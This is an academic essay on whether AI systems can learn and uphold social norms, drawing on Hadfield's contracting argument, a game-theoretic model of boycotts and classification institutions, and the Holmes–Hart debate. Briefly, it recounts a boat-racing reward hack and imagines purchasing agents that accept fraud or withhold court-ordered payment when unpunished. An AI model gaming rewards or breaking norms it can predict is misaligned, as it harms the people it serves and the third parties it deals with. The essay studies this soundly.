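# Shared Normative Reasoning: Whether AI Systems Can Learn and Support Collective Norms

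## Social norms and the case for aligning AI systems to them

Social norms are a group's shared rules about acceptable conduct, which its members uphold by penalizing violations. They cover much more than law does, including how close to stand to a stranger, whom to serve first, and what one may say about a colleague. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Most of its methods align a system either with the wishes of individual people or with a text that a developer has written. Since 2018, a smaller line of work, much of it by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors, has proposed that an AI system should instead be able to work out what the group around it treats as acceptable, much as a newcomer to a workplace or a country does, and act accordingly.

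### What makes a rule a norm

A norm is a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or not, together with the expectation that violations draw sanctions, meaning any penalty that others impose. In a bakery queue, for example, the customers agree that cutting in line is unacceptable, and each expects that anyone who does it will be sanctioned somehow. In a September 2020 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto wrote up as *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield described sanctions ranging from a raised eyebrow through fines to prison and expulsion from the community.

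The customer who lost her place is defending her own interest if she objects, but a man further ahead who tells the intruder off has lost nothing. His rebuke is third-party punishment, a sanction from someone who was not the victim of the violation. Such punishment lets a norm protect people who are too timid or weak to protect themselves, and Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast built their model of social order on it.

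The customers will eventually disagree about a case, such as whether a woman who left the line to fetch a jar of jam keeps her place. A classification institution is the practice or body whose judgments of acceptable conduct a group treats as authoritative. In the bakery, it may be just the customers' way of talking such things over, or the baker's word. Larger societies have elders, legislatures and courts.

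Much of the regular behaviour in the shop has nothing to do with norms. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from other regular behaviour by what people expect of one another. The entry *Social Norms* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this approach with clarifying a distinction that social scientists often overlook. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do, while normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. Someone who follows a social norm has both, and her wish to conform depends on them.

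Suppose most customers come before nine because the bread is still warm. This is a habit, since each would do so whatever the others did. Suppose also that the line always runs along the left-hand wall. This is a convention, and empirical expectations alone can sustain it. Nobody has to enforce it, since a person who waits by the right-hand wall only inconveniences herself. A review of Bicchieri's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of driving on a settled side of the road. The law punishes driving on the wrong side too, but most drivers would keep to their side without it. A moral principle needs neither kind of expectation. A customer who would refuse to shove past a frail old man, even in a shop where everybody shoved, has an unconditional preference. In *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri notes that a custom may become a social norm and later revert to a custom, and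 mentions the white wedding dress.

A machine that has to learn norms cannot tell these cases apart just by watching what customers do. It would see them arrive early, line up on the left and wait their turn, but it could not tell which departure would bring a rebuke. To learn that, it needs evidence of how people react to violations. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, another entry in the Stanford encyclopedia, describes norms as group rules that show up in common behaviour and are kept in place by social sanctions and pressure. Written rules can also mislead. In Hadfield's example, someone who sees many drivers run a red light in the middle of the night, when there is no traffic, may conclude that the community accepts this even if the traffic code forbids it.

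### Preferences and written principles as targets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from people's preferences. Annotators compare answers and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts these choices and train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Annotators are usually assumed to choose an option c with probability proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility to the annotator and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Text-based methods start from a document instead. In constitutional training, a model criticises its own draft answers using written principles and revises them, and developers train it further on the revisions. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution,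 is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, object that these methods align a system with individuals, or with aggregates of individuals, and so miss what happens between the members of a group. A paper on AI agents and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University calls the existing methods worth pursuing, but criticizes them for assuming that developers can elicit values exhaustively and then encode them as fixed parameters.

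The complaint that a constitution is fixed seems the stronger one. A constitution need not be an average of anyone's preferences, and it could describe a group's norms rather well when it is written, but it cannot follow them as they change. In the first autumn of the Covid pandemic, Hadfield remarked that a year earlier she would have violated a rule by walking outside in a mask, and that by then there was nothing silly about wearing one. Norms are also too numerous to list. Wynn and colleagues describe normative environments as so dense that almost every behaviour is classified, even if only as permitted. On their account, letting people choose what they read is as much a norm as banning blasphemous books.

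### The incompleteness argument

The main case for giving AI systems access to norms comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the designer of an AI system to a principal, the economist's term for someone who engages an agent to act on their behalf, and draw on what economists and lawyers have learned about contracts.

They start from the premise that no instruction covers every case. A complete contingent contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, and people routinely cannot write one. They cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court could not verify some of the facts that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on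 purpose because they expect to renegotiate later or trust a judge with better information to fill them.

A reward function, which assigns a value to each action an AI agent can take in each situation, has gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once gave a system points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a complete contract for a language model would need a correct reward for every pair of input and output, and there are too many possible outputs for anyone to cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so better engineering will not eliminate the problem.

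Among humans, norms and law outside a contract fill its gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from a 2016 paper on AI accidents, in which a robot earns rewards for moving boxes across a room. When a vase of water stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't include vases. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase. Her contract has an implied term about breakage, because she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job, get a bad name among employers, or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so they are willing to sign an incomplete contract.

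The implied term also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the answer changes again.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer from this that an AI agent needs access to the same source. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on normative resources outside the reward function. The machine needs the ability to predict how the community would classify an act, and a mechanism that makes a predicted verdict of "wrongful" count against the act. They don't want designers to load the community's norms into the machine, which they consider as hopeless as writing the complete contract. For the mechanism, they think guilt and shame, which people feel when they imagine a public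 judgment, look like a better model than damages and dismissal, which seem hard to transfer to a robot.

This last inference is the weakest step in the argument. People complete their contracts through norms, but that does not prove that machines must. A designer could penalise the robot for any large effect on its surroundings, or have it ask what to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the vase example to answer the first suggestion, arguing that no general penalty on impact handles both the urgent medical delivery and the sacred object. Asking works when the robot has few questions and someone is there to answer them.

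The vase example is also weaker than it once was, because a current language model has learned from so much writing about human life that it would presumably avoid breaking the vase without special machinery. The argument then has to rest on norms that are local, recent or disputed. Wynn and colleagues make this version of the argument, claiming that norms change too fast, and differ too much between communities, for knowledge from training to keep up.

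The Knight Institute paper describes such a case. A large retailer instructs an AI agent to choose its suppliers by price, quality and record of honouring contracts. There may be thousands of suppliers, so constant human supervision would cost too much. A local elected official then sends a message urging the retailer to stop buying from one of them. In one version, the supplier has allegedly opposed the official's re-election. In others, it has allegedly engaged in unfair labour practices or insulted a wealthy local resident.

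The retailer's instructions contain nothing about officials. An agent that followed them literally would ignore the message in every version, and would keep buying even from a firm whose treatment of its workers most of the community condemns. The retailer's preferences are not enough to decide what the agent should do either. A retailer that hopes for a building permit may be eager to please the official, and the supplier, its competitors and the voters all have a stake in the decision.

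A written principle against yielding to political pressure covers the re-election version. It doesn't settle the labour version, which also depends on whether anyone has established the allegation in law and whether people dispute the regulation itself. In the version with the insulted resident, one community might see a breach of civility and another a favour to the rich that no ordinary citizen would get. The sender and the request are the same in all three versions, but the likely classification of the retailer's response changes. A human purchasing manager would judge how the response is likely to be classified by drawing on colleagues, lawyers, the press and a sense of what customers will tolerate.

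The paper adds that the norms and laws that fill the gaps in an instruction have gaps of their own, which the vase story does not show. General rules always leave room for doubt about particular cases, and communities maintain courts and similar bodies partly for this reason. Because an agent cannot just look up the answer, it has to predict how the relevant institution would decide, and then whether officials and ordinary people would act on the decision.

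### Norms that belong to a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a different case for norms, one that would hold even if a designer could specify all of a user's preferences. People construct their preferences from values, reasons and the norms around them. These preferences vary by context and change over time, sometimes because a person has adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant that serves someone across many settings would therefore face several conflicting sets of preferences, and it could not tell from the preferences alone which set to follow.

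Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system be aligned with the normative standards that fit its social role. For a self-driving car, these include the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, they form the ideal of a good assistant, which admits its uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user, and may refuse to harm other people. All relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these standards.

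In another of the Knight Institute's scenarios, a supplier that has failed to deliver recent orders on time wants a new contract, and in return offers to report falsely to a regulator that the retailer's competitor has sold unsafe products. The retailer might profit from this and might privately welcome it, which would give an agent that only matched the retailer's preferences a reason to accept. An agent that met the standards of an honest buyer would refuse.

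Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems to standards that people have agreed to, or would agree to on fair terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the norms a community actually enforces. The two proposals lead to different recommendations when a community enforces an unfair norm.

A defender of preference-based alignment can answer that norms are another kind of preference data. For example, an annotator who marks down an insulting answer is reporting a norm. People also care about others and dislike breaking rules, so a model of their utility can include a weight on other people's utilities and a penalty for violations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe such models.

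They grant much of this. They point out that RLHF annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. The method therefore already teaches models an approximation of the norms of a role, even though its developers describe it as matching preferences. This is hard to reconcile with Wynn and colleagues' view that RLHF cannot capture norms at all, although the method conveys norms as a particular set of annotators saw them at the time.

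So the reply seems right about data, but it is weaker as an account of what the system should aim at, because what people prefer can differ from what a group treats as acceptable. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users might say that they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but their answers would not settle the legal and moral question. A rule can also survive when nearly every member of a group privately wishes it gone, as long as each thinks the others would object if it were broken, because normative expectations are beliefs about other people. A newcomer who relied on a survey of private preferences would break the rule and be sanctioned.

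Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that norms emerge from the interaction of many people and do not reduce to preferences. People often come to prefer an act only after estimating how their community would respond to it. A defender of preference-based models could include those estimates too, but the model would then be predicting a group's classifications, and the two approaches would differ in little more than name.

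### Competence and compliance

An agent that can predict a group's verdicts may still have no commitment to them. Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the conduct that caused them, and adjust, including in an unfamiliar group. Normative compliance is keeping to the group's classifications even where a violation would go unpunished. When the supplier offers a false report, a merely competent agent would estimate the chance that the fraud is discovered, and would have no reason to refuse if that chance were small enough. A compliant agent would refuse regardless. The Knight Institute paper calls the competent agent effective and the compliant one trustworthy. A compliant agent still needs competence, because if it can't read a new group's norms, it will break rules it was willing to follow.

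The first question for AI systems is whether they can learn collective norms. Some recent evidence supports pessimism. Wynn and colleagues put a language-model agent into groups that shared their reasoning only with members who followed an unstated rule. Agents with only a memory of earlier rounds failed to learn the rule, even though doing so would have made their own answers more accurate.

The other question is whether AI systems can support the norms of the communities they enter. The Knight Institute paper argues that social order depends on many small acts of criticism and refusal by ordinary people, such as declining to do business with a firm that ignores court orders. If companies delegate buying and hiring to AI agents that never refuse anyone on such grounds, such a firm has one less reason to obey the courts, even if every agent obeys the law itself.

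## How a shared definition of wrongdoing keeps order

A customer who stops dealing with a dishonest firm has to find another supplier or go without, and if she is the only one who stops, the firm may hardly notice. Keeping order through ordinary people's refusals therefore requires enough of them to refuse at the same time, which they can do only if they agree on which conduct calls for it. Hadfield and Weingast (2012) modeled this problem mathematically in *What is Law?* and showed that a group can deter wrongdoing without police or government, provided that some institution classifies conduct for everyone.

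They left out the state partly for historical reasons. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), a later review article, points out that ancient Athens had a good deal of legal order without a specialised enforcement agency. Medieval Iceland and gold-rush California are other examples. Most economists and political scientists had defined law as rules that a government enforces, which makes it hard to ask how law arises without an effective government. Hadfield and Weingast instead say that legal order exists when people mostly avoid wrongful conduct, an identifiable body has deliberately chosen what counts as wrongful, and wrongful acts carry some penalty. The requirement of deliberate choice distinguishes law from customs that nobody designed.

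### Two buyers and one seller

The model has two buyers, A and B, who buy a good from the same seller in every period, indefinitely. Each pays a price P in advance for a good worth V to her, and the seller then spends c to deliver it as promised. For each buyer in each period, there is a probability θ that the seller can save c by cheating, which means making a delivery that is worthless to her. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other. Nobody can fine the seller or take the money back, so a buyer can punish the seller only by buying nothing for one period. She always gives up an expected gain by doing this, because buying is profitable on average even from a seller who cheats at every opportunity.

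An earlier draft of the article, Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011), gives the condition under which a boycott deters the seller. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight he gives to next period's money compared with this period's. Over two periods, he earns 2(P − c)(1 + δ) if he serves both buyers honestly. If he cheats one buyer and she alone boycotts him, he earns P + (P − c) + δ(P − c). If both boycott him, he earns only P + (P − c). One boycotter therefore fails to deter him, and two succeed, when

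δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

If P = 10, δ = 0.9 and c = 5.5, then c lies between the two bounds, 4.74 and 6.43. The seller earns 17.1 by dealing honestly. If he cheats one buyer, he earns 18.55 when only that buyer walks away and 14.5 when both do. If c were below 4.74, the wronged buyer could deter him by walking away alone, and if it were above 6.43, even a one-period boycott by both buyers would not stop him.

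The buyers now have to know when to boycott, and Hadfield and Weingast deliberately make this hard by giving each buyer an "idiosyncratic logic", a private way of judging whether a delivery breaks her contract. For example, most manufacturers may accept delivery within ten days, but B runs her factory with almost no stock, so a week's delay shuts it down. Neither A nor the seller can work out everything that B would count as a breach. Most earlier models of reputation assumed that everyone classifies the same acts as cheating. If that were true, the buyers would not need an institution to define wrongs, though they might need one to spread news of who had cheated.

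Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a third party whose classifications anyone can consult. In their model, it only classifies acts and has no power to punish anyone. It supplies what they call a common logic, a public system of reasoning that gives everyone the same classification of an act. Their examples include village customs as the elders state them, rabbinical teachings, the Archbishop of Hamburg and the United States Supreme Court. They later called the third party a classification institution. The name comes from machine learning, where a classifier sorts items into labelled categories, as a spam filter sorts email.

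### When a boycott is worth its cost

A common logic is unlikely to match either buyer's private judgment exactly. For each buyer, let r be the probability that a delivery she privately considers wrong is also wrong under the common logic. Even if the threat of a joint boycott prevents every wrong the common logic covers, she still suffers the fraction 1 − r that it does not cover. Her expected profit per period is then (1 − (1 − r)θ)V − P.

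With V = 20 and θ = 0.2, a buyer earns 6 per period from an undeterred seller and 10 from one who never cheats her. Under a common logic, she earns 6 + 4r.

The story in the draft begins after a delivery that is wrongful under one of the available logics. In period 1, A boycotts alone and announces which common logic she is using. In period 2, she boycotts again, and B decides whether to join her. If B joins, everyone expects joint boycotts in future, and from period 3 the seller avoids anything that is wrongful under the common logic. If B doesn't join, nobody boycotts again and the seller cheats whenever he can.

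B gives up one period's profit, which is 6, and gains 4r in every later period. At δ = 0.9, an income of 1 per period starting next period is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 9 today, so she joins if 36r is at least 6. That requires r of about 0.17. The general condition is

r ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ) · K, where K = ((1 − θ)V − P)/(θV).

K is the profit a buyer loses in one period of boycott divided by the extra profit perfect deterrence would bring her per period. Here it is 6/4, or 1.5.

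A gives up two periods' profit without knowing whether B will follow. If she thinks that B will join with probability p, her condition is

r ≥ (1/p) · ((1 − δ²)/δ²) · K.

With p = 0.8, she gives up 6 now and 6 next period, worth 11.4 in total, and expects to gain 25.92r. She needs r to be at least about 0.44, more than two and a half times B's minimum. But she can't just pick the logic that suits her best, because B will refuse to join if that logic rarely protects B.

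Either condition can be impossible to meet. If A puts the probability of B's joining below about 0.35, even a common logic that matched her own judgment perfectly would not induce her to start. If δ is below 0.6, B will not join under any common logic. More frequent cheating makes both buyers readier to act, since a boycott then costs less and deterrence is worth more. At θ = 0.4, B's minimum falls to about 0.03. (The final version of the article leaves out how the boycotts begin and gives both buyers a single condition.)

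### Why A boycotts when the seller wrongs B

Suppose joint boycotts are established and the seller then cheats B by mistake. A has lost nothing, and a boycott would lower her payoff by 6. She boycotts anyway because of what the others would conclude if she didn't.

Each buyer's circumstances change over time, so the others can't be sure that the common logic still suits her well enough. Let ε be the probability that it no longer does. If A boycotts, B and the seller learn that it still suits her. If A keeps buying, both conclude that it doesn't. B sees no point in boycotting alone, and the seller can cheat both buyers from then on. So A weighs 6 now against 4r in every later period, the same comparison B made when she joined.

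This reasoning works only if there is some doubt, but not too much. If everyone were certain that the common logic suited A, her failure to boycott would reveal nothing, and she could safely skip this boycott. With ε = 0.1, a buyer needs an r of about 0.19 to keep boycotting. Once ε passes about 0.32, the seller expects to keep a customer often enough that cheating is profitable again.

An easier way to get buyers to join a boycott would be to punish any buyer who didn't, then anyone who failed to punish that buyer, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast exclude such strategies because it is hard to find a reason to follow them other than that everyone else does. Buyers who disagree about what counts as cheating would also disagree about who had wrongly failed to punish it.

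Older theories of law as coordination relied on games like the economist Thomas Schelling's, in which two people want to meet in New York and need only settle on Grand Central Station or the Empire State Building. Once each knows where the other is going, neither wants to go anywhere else. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, however, a buyer may know exactly what counts as wrong under the common logic and still keep buying, because it covers too few of the wrongs that matter to her. According to *Normative Modules* (2024), which applies the model to AI agents, third-party punishment turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination. That seems right only where the common logic already suits everyone who must take part in the punishment.

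### What a common logic has to be like

Hadfield and Weingast use the model to work out which features a common logic must have for people to keep punishing the conduct it defines as wrong.

The shared definition has to be general in two senses. First, it must cover the circumstances of both buyers, since a boycott without B fails and B will not join one that protects only A. They later call this universality, though it extends only to people whose help is needed to punish the seller, so a third buyer whose boycott made no difference could go unprotected. Second, it must consist of principles or past decisions that people can extend to new cases. The third party cannot list every delivery that would harm B's unusual factory, so B must be able to apply the published principles or decisions to a case that perhaps only she can foresee.

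The common logic has to be public so that the buyers and the seller can find the same answer. Each must also know that the others use the same source, know that the others know this, and so on, which economists call common knowledge. This leaves little room for ambiguity. A buyer who is fairly sure that a late delivery was wrongful may still hold back because she doubts that the other buyer agrees. Ambiguity also makes it harder for buyers to learn from whether others join a boycott. If the buyers often read the common logic differently, B cannot tell whether A kept buying because the common logic no longer suits her or because she thought the delivery was acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that someone must have the authority to settle doubtful cases. A supreme court can do this, as could the Law Speaker in medieval Iceland.

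The buyers need the common logic to stay stable for much longer than the seller does. He needs the rules to hold only from the time he acts until someone judges his delivery, but the buyers lose by boycotting now and recover the loss slowly. If r is 0.5 in the example, B breaks even after four periods of deterrence, while A, who moved first and was unsure of B, needs 21. Decisions must also apply to future conduct and follow from the principles already published, or the buyers could not predict what protection a boycott would give them.

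Impersonal reasoning gives the same answer whoever applies it. If the outcome depended on the judge's interests, B would have to predict the judge as well as the rules. For the same reason, A cannot offer her own judgment as the standard. The process must also be open to new claims. Sooner or later, a case will arise at B's factory that nobody has considered. B will trust the common logic more if she can present her evidence and argue that the delay is wrong under its principles. If the third party then gives its reasons in public, A can use them to predict later decisions.

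The legal philosopher Lon Fuller arrived at a similar list in 1964 through different reasoning. He described law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules" and set out eight requirements that officials must meet for it to succeed: rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and stable, and officials must apply them as announced. Fuller thought that governing in this way respects people as responsible agents who direct their own lives. In the model, the requirements come from what it takes to get buyers to join a boycott, and those buyers want their goods and have no interest in respect or fairness.

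Hadfield and Weingast's list includes seven of Fuller's eight requirements, leaving out only that rules be possible to obey. Their model doesn't need this requirement because the seller can always deliver properly by spending c, but a similar argument would presumably support it. A threat cannot deter a seller from something he is unable to avoid, so boycotts would hurt the buyers and bring them nothing. Hadfield and Weingast add a single authority, neutral reasoning and an open process. The last of these is close to a proposal by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues on grounds of human dignity that the rule of law includes a hearing, the right to present evidence and a reasoned decision.

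In 2014, Hadfield and Weingast wrote that order can be achieved "only if" the institution has such features, but their derivation is looser than that. They are more careful in the draft, where they assume from the start that the common logic is public and stable, claim to show only that clarity and uniqueness are sufficient, and offer much of the rest as interpretation or conjecture. The requirement that the common logic cover both buyers follows directly from the model, but the case for impersonal reasoning does not. They acknowledge that with only three parties, an arbiter who answered every question by personal judgment may seem to be enough. They object that asking him each time would be costly, would expose private information, and would overwhelm him in a larger market. These objections are sensible, but the equations include none of these problems.

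### What the model leaves open

The International Center for Law & Economics' *What is Law?*, a short review of the article, calls the model an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. The model shows that self-interested people could sustain such an order under the stated assumptions, but not that medieval merchants or anyone else actually did so for these reasons.

The model also doesn't explain how a group comes to share one common logic when several would work. In the example, one candidate might have an r of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, and another 0.45 for A and 0.9 for B. Both meet the conditions. Under the first, A earns 9.6 per period and B earns 6.8. Under the second, A earns 7.8 and B earns 9.6. The buyers would disagree about which to adopt, and Hadfield and Weingast leave the choice to future work. *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal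 Order* (2017), a review of two other books, argues that game theory in general cannot predict the size or shape of cooperative arrangements. The objection applies here too, and it matters because the choice of common logic determines how well each person is protected.

The model also makes strong assumptions about its agents. They live forever, calculate discounted profits, and conclude from one missed boycott that the other buyer has permanently abandoned the common logic. A single lapse can therefore end the order for good, even though real people make mistakes and forgive each other. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that the model would also work if buyers waited for several failed boycotts before drawing that conclusion, but they have not proved it.

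Free riding is a larger problem. A boycott by two buyers needs both of them, but in a town of thousands no single person is indispensable, so everyone may leave the boycott to others. Hadfield and Weingast answer that a free rider still loses something, because her absence lowers other people's confidence in the common logic. They also note that often only a few people are in a position to punish a given violation. This is persuasive for a guild or a village, but less so for a large anonymous market, where people learn almost nothing from one person's absence. Hadfield and Weingast themselves suggest that free riding may be a key reason states took over enforcement.

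Ordinary people's cooperation still matters when there is a state. In *The Problem of Social Order* (2017), Hadfield argues that coercion itself depends on coordinating and motivating ordinary people to punish wrongdoing, at least until a society has a wealthy and stable government and perhaps even then. She and Weingast also wonder whether a state that could enforce everything alone would remain under the rule of law, since it would no longer need general or open rules to win its citizens' help. Lisa Austin, reviewing a follow-up paper for Jotwell in 2016, highlighted their claim that people require more from a legal system before they will help enforce it than before they will obey it. She applied the argument to police who get information from telecom and internet companies where they once needed witnesses to come forward. Police who can do without witnesses may have less reason to keep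 to the rule of law.

### Other explanations of why people punish

People punish violators even when doing so leaves them worse off. Anthropologists have described how the Ju/'hoansi of north-eastern Namibia criticise and mock those who break norms. In experiments on several continents, participants have given up money to penalise a violator, with no immediate material benefit to themselves. Hadfield and Weingast propose that people punish to show that the common logic still suits them, but there are several competing explanations.

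Some behavioural economists think that people have a taste for punishment, perhaps because rule-breakers make them angry. Someone with this taste would punish even in secret, and even when the rule did her no good. It is hard to explain how this taste evolved, because everyone in a group benefits from deterrence but only the punishers bear the burden of punishing. People who lack the taste should therefore do better and eventually outnumber those who have it.

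Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson offered one solution in 1992. They showed that selection can favour punishers if the group also punishes those who fail to punish. This can make punishment stable for nearly any rule, which is why their title refers to the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Their result therefore does not explain why a group's rules should be general or open. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people can withdraw their support from rules that serve them badly, which at least gives the institution a reason to serve those whose support it needs.

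A later model, published by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in 2010, comes closer to theirs. In it, punishing becomes less burdensome as more people take part, and individuals can signal that they are willing to punish before they take on that burden. Punishers and non-punishers can then coexist, typically with just enough punishers in a group to make the effort worthwhile.

Punishment may also be a way to earn trust. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) used language-model agents to replicate a 2016 experiment in which people sent more money to partners who had paid to punish someone else's selfishness. When others could see the decision, 64.8 percent of the agents punished, compared with 48.9 percent in private. The paper attributes the difference to concern for reputation, but nearly half of the agents punished with no audience, so reputation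 cannot be the whole explanation even in the simulation. The simulation is weak evidence about humans, because every agent punished when the agents lacked distinct personas, and unless prompted to consider a partner's past behaviour, they trusted punishers no more than anyone else.

Reputation probably works better in some communities than in others. *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms* (2016) simulates communities in which individuals know which of their neighbours punish. Third-party punishment spreads where ties are strong and people seldom move, because clusters of punishers bring about cooperation around them and then benefit from it. It does not evolve where ties are weak and people move often.

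These theories make different predictions about a buyer who changes her business so that the common logic no longer protects her. On Hadfield and Weingast's account, she stops joining boycotts. If she punished to look trustworthy, she should continue as long as others are watching, and if she had a taste for punishment, she should continue even when they aren't. Hadfield and Weingast did not test this, and one person could have more than one motive. Their model best supports the weaker claim that order does not require a taste for punishment.

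### Why the model might apply to artificial agents

That weaker claim is also the main reason to think that the model could hold for machines. If third-party punishment depended on evolved anger, there would be little reason to expect it from a computer program. But the buyers in the model feel no anger and have no sense of fairness. They observe what the seller does, consult a classification, compare costs and revise their beliefs about one another, all of which an AI agent could in principle do. Hadfield and Weingast also say that the model is not specific to trade. It can describe any relationship, such as that between a landlord and his serfs, in which one party may exploit several others who can each impose some penalty.

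*Normative Modules* therefore uses the framework to guide the design of agents that run on language models. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) studies a narrower problem with simulated agents that learn by experience. The environment labels every action as punishable or not, so the agents never have to agree on a common logic. They have to learn whether to follow these labels and whether to penalise others who don't.

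Unlike the buyers in the model, an AI agent that buys on a company's behalf has no profits of its own, so it will bear the cost of a boycott only if the company counts future deterrence as part of the agent's job. An agent that exists for a single purchase has, in effect, a discount factor close to zero, and in the worked example B stays out of the boycott at anything below 0.6. Other traders would also have to see that the agent had declined to buy and know which common logic it had applied, which may require institutions built for AI agents. In one respect, AI agents may fit the model better than people do. Hadfield and Weingast assume that consulting the common logic costs nothing, which is false for a merchant who has to hire a lawyer but may be nearly true for an agent that can search thousands of past decisions before each purchase.

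## Predicting punishment and accepting a rule

An AI agent that can search thousands of past decisions will often identify what a community treats as wrong, but it may still do it. Suppose a small claims court orders a retailer to pay a supplier for earlier deliveries, and the supplier asks the retailer's AI purchasing agent for the money before shipping the next order. An agent that acts only to avoid trouble will pay if the retailer depends on this supplier. But if the supplier depends on the retailer, the supplier's owner may be afraid to press the claim, and the agent may withhold the money.

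Legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether following a rule involves anything beyond predicting punishment. Their argument matters for the AI proposal because much of what the proposal requires of an agent is prediction. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, defines normative reasoning as predicting how a group will classify an act.

### Holmes's bad man

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known statement of the predictive view in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He begins by asking why people pay lawyers. His answer is that courts can call on the full power of the state, and people want to know when they risk facing it. Lawyers study statutes and old cases to predict this. Holmes concludes that a legal duty is "nothing but a prediction" that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court.

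The forecaster has to learn which facts affect the court's decision. A lawyer doesn't mention that his client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because he foresees that the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. The forecaster also can't rely on logic alone. Holmes thought that judges' conclusions rest on judgments, often unconscious, about which policies matter more, and that "You can give any conclusion a logical form." Hadfield similarly argues against constitutional training by denying that normative reasoning is deduction from written principles.

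Holmes asks his audience to look at the law as a bad man would, in order to separate it from morality. The bad man does not care about his neighbours' ethical rules, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He sees hardly any difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. To him, a duty to keep a contract means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes denies that this is cynicism. He calls the law the "external deposit of our moral life" and recommends the bad man's view only to people who want to know the law and nothing more.

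An artificial bad man would need a good forecast of what courts and other people will do, and something to lose. The second requirement may be harder to meet. Hadfield points out that a society could trace every agent to a human who answers for it, or could make the agent a legal person, as it did with corporations, so that a court could seize its assets. Without either measure, the agent would have little to lose from legal penalties.

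The bad man's forecast combines a prediction of what a court would decide with a prediction of whether the case will ever reach court. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell separate the two in their Knight Institute paper. In the small claims case, the agent can be certain about the classification because the court has already ruled, and still expect to get away with not paying.

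### Hart and the internal point of view

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) called Holmes a heroic figure whose writing was always clear, even when it did not convince. But in *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart rejected the idea that a duty is a prediction.

One of his objections is that a judge who punishes an offender treats the breach of the rule as her reason for doing so. If the rule were only a forecast of what courts will do, a judge who wanted to know the law would have to forecast her own decision, which would not help her make it. Lawyers can predict judges' decisions only because judges base them on something other than a prediction.

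Hart also describes a man who has an obligation to report for military service but has fled the country or bribed the police. He has no chance of being punished, yet it makes sense to say that he still has the obligation. If "obligation" meant "likely punishment", that statement would contradict itself. Likewise, the retailer still owes the money when its supplier is too frightened to collect. This objection is strong against a theory that defines duties by the likelihood of punishment. It is weaker against Hadfield's definition, because an agent can predict that a court would classify an act as wrongful even when nobody will bring the case.

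Hart's broadest complaint is that prediction leaves out how people who accept a rule use it. An observer who knew nothing about traffic rules could learn that a red light means cars will probably stop, much as dark clouds mean it will probably rain. But drivers treat the red light as a signal to stop. If one drives through it, the others think they have good reason to criticise him, even if they expect no one to say anything.

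Hart called this attitude the internal point of view, which means accepting a pattern of conduct as a standard for the whole group. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, warns that the phrase does not mean the point of view of an insider, because the bad man is an insider too. On his reading, a person accepts a rule when she intends to conform to it, criticises others who don't, doesn't object when other people criticise violators, and expresses her criticism in words such as "ought" and "wrong". A man who accepts that men should bare their heads in church takes off his hat and may reproach himself if he forgets. By contrast, someone with a habit of saying "um" is unlikely to reproach himself for not saying it.

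Acceptance in this sense does not require moral approval or any particular feeling. People may accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, respect for tradition or a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect her pay. Hart's standard is therefore easier to apply to machines than it first appears. He describes acceptance as a standing disposition to guide one's own conduct by a rule and to criticise departures from it, and a machine could seemingly have such a disposition whether or not it has any inner experience. A purchasing agent that accepted the duty to pay court-ordered debts would pay them regardless of which side depended on the other. It would also judge a supplier less favourably for ignoring such orders.

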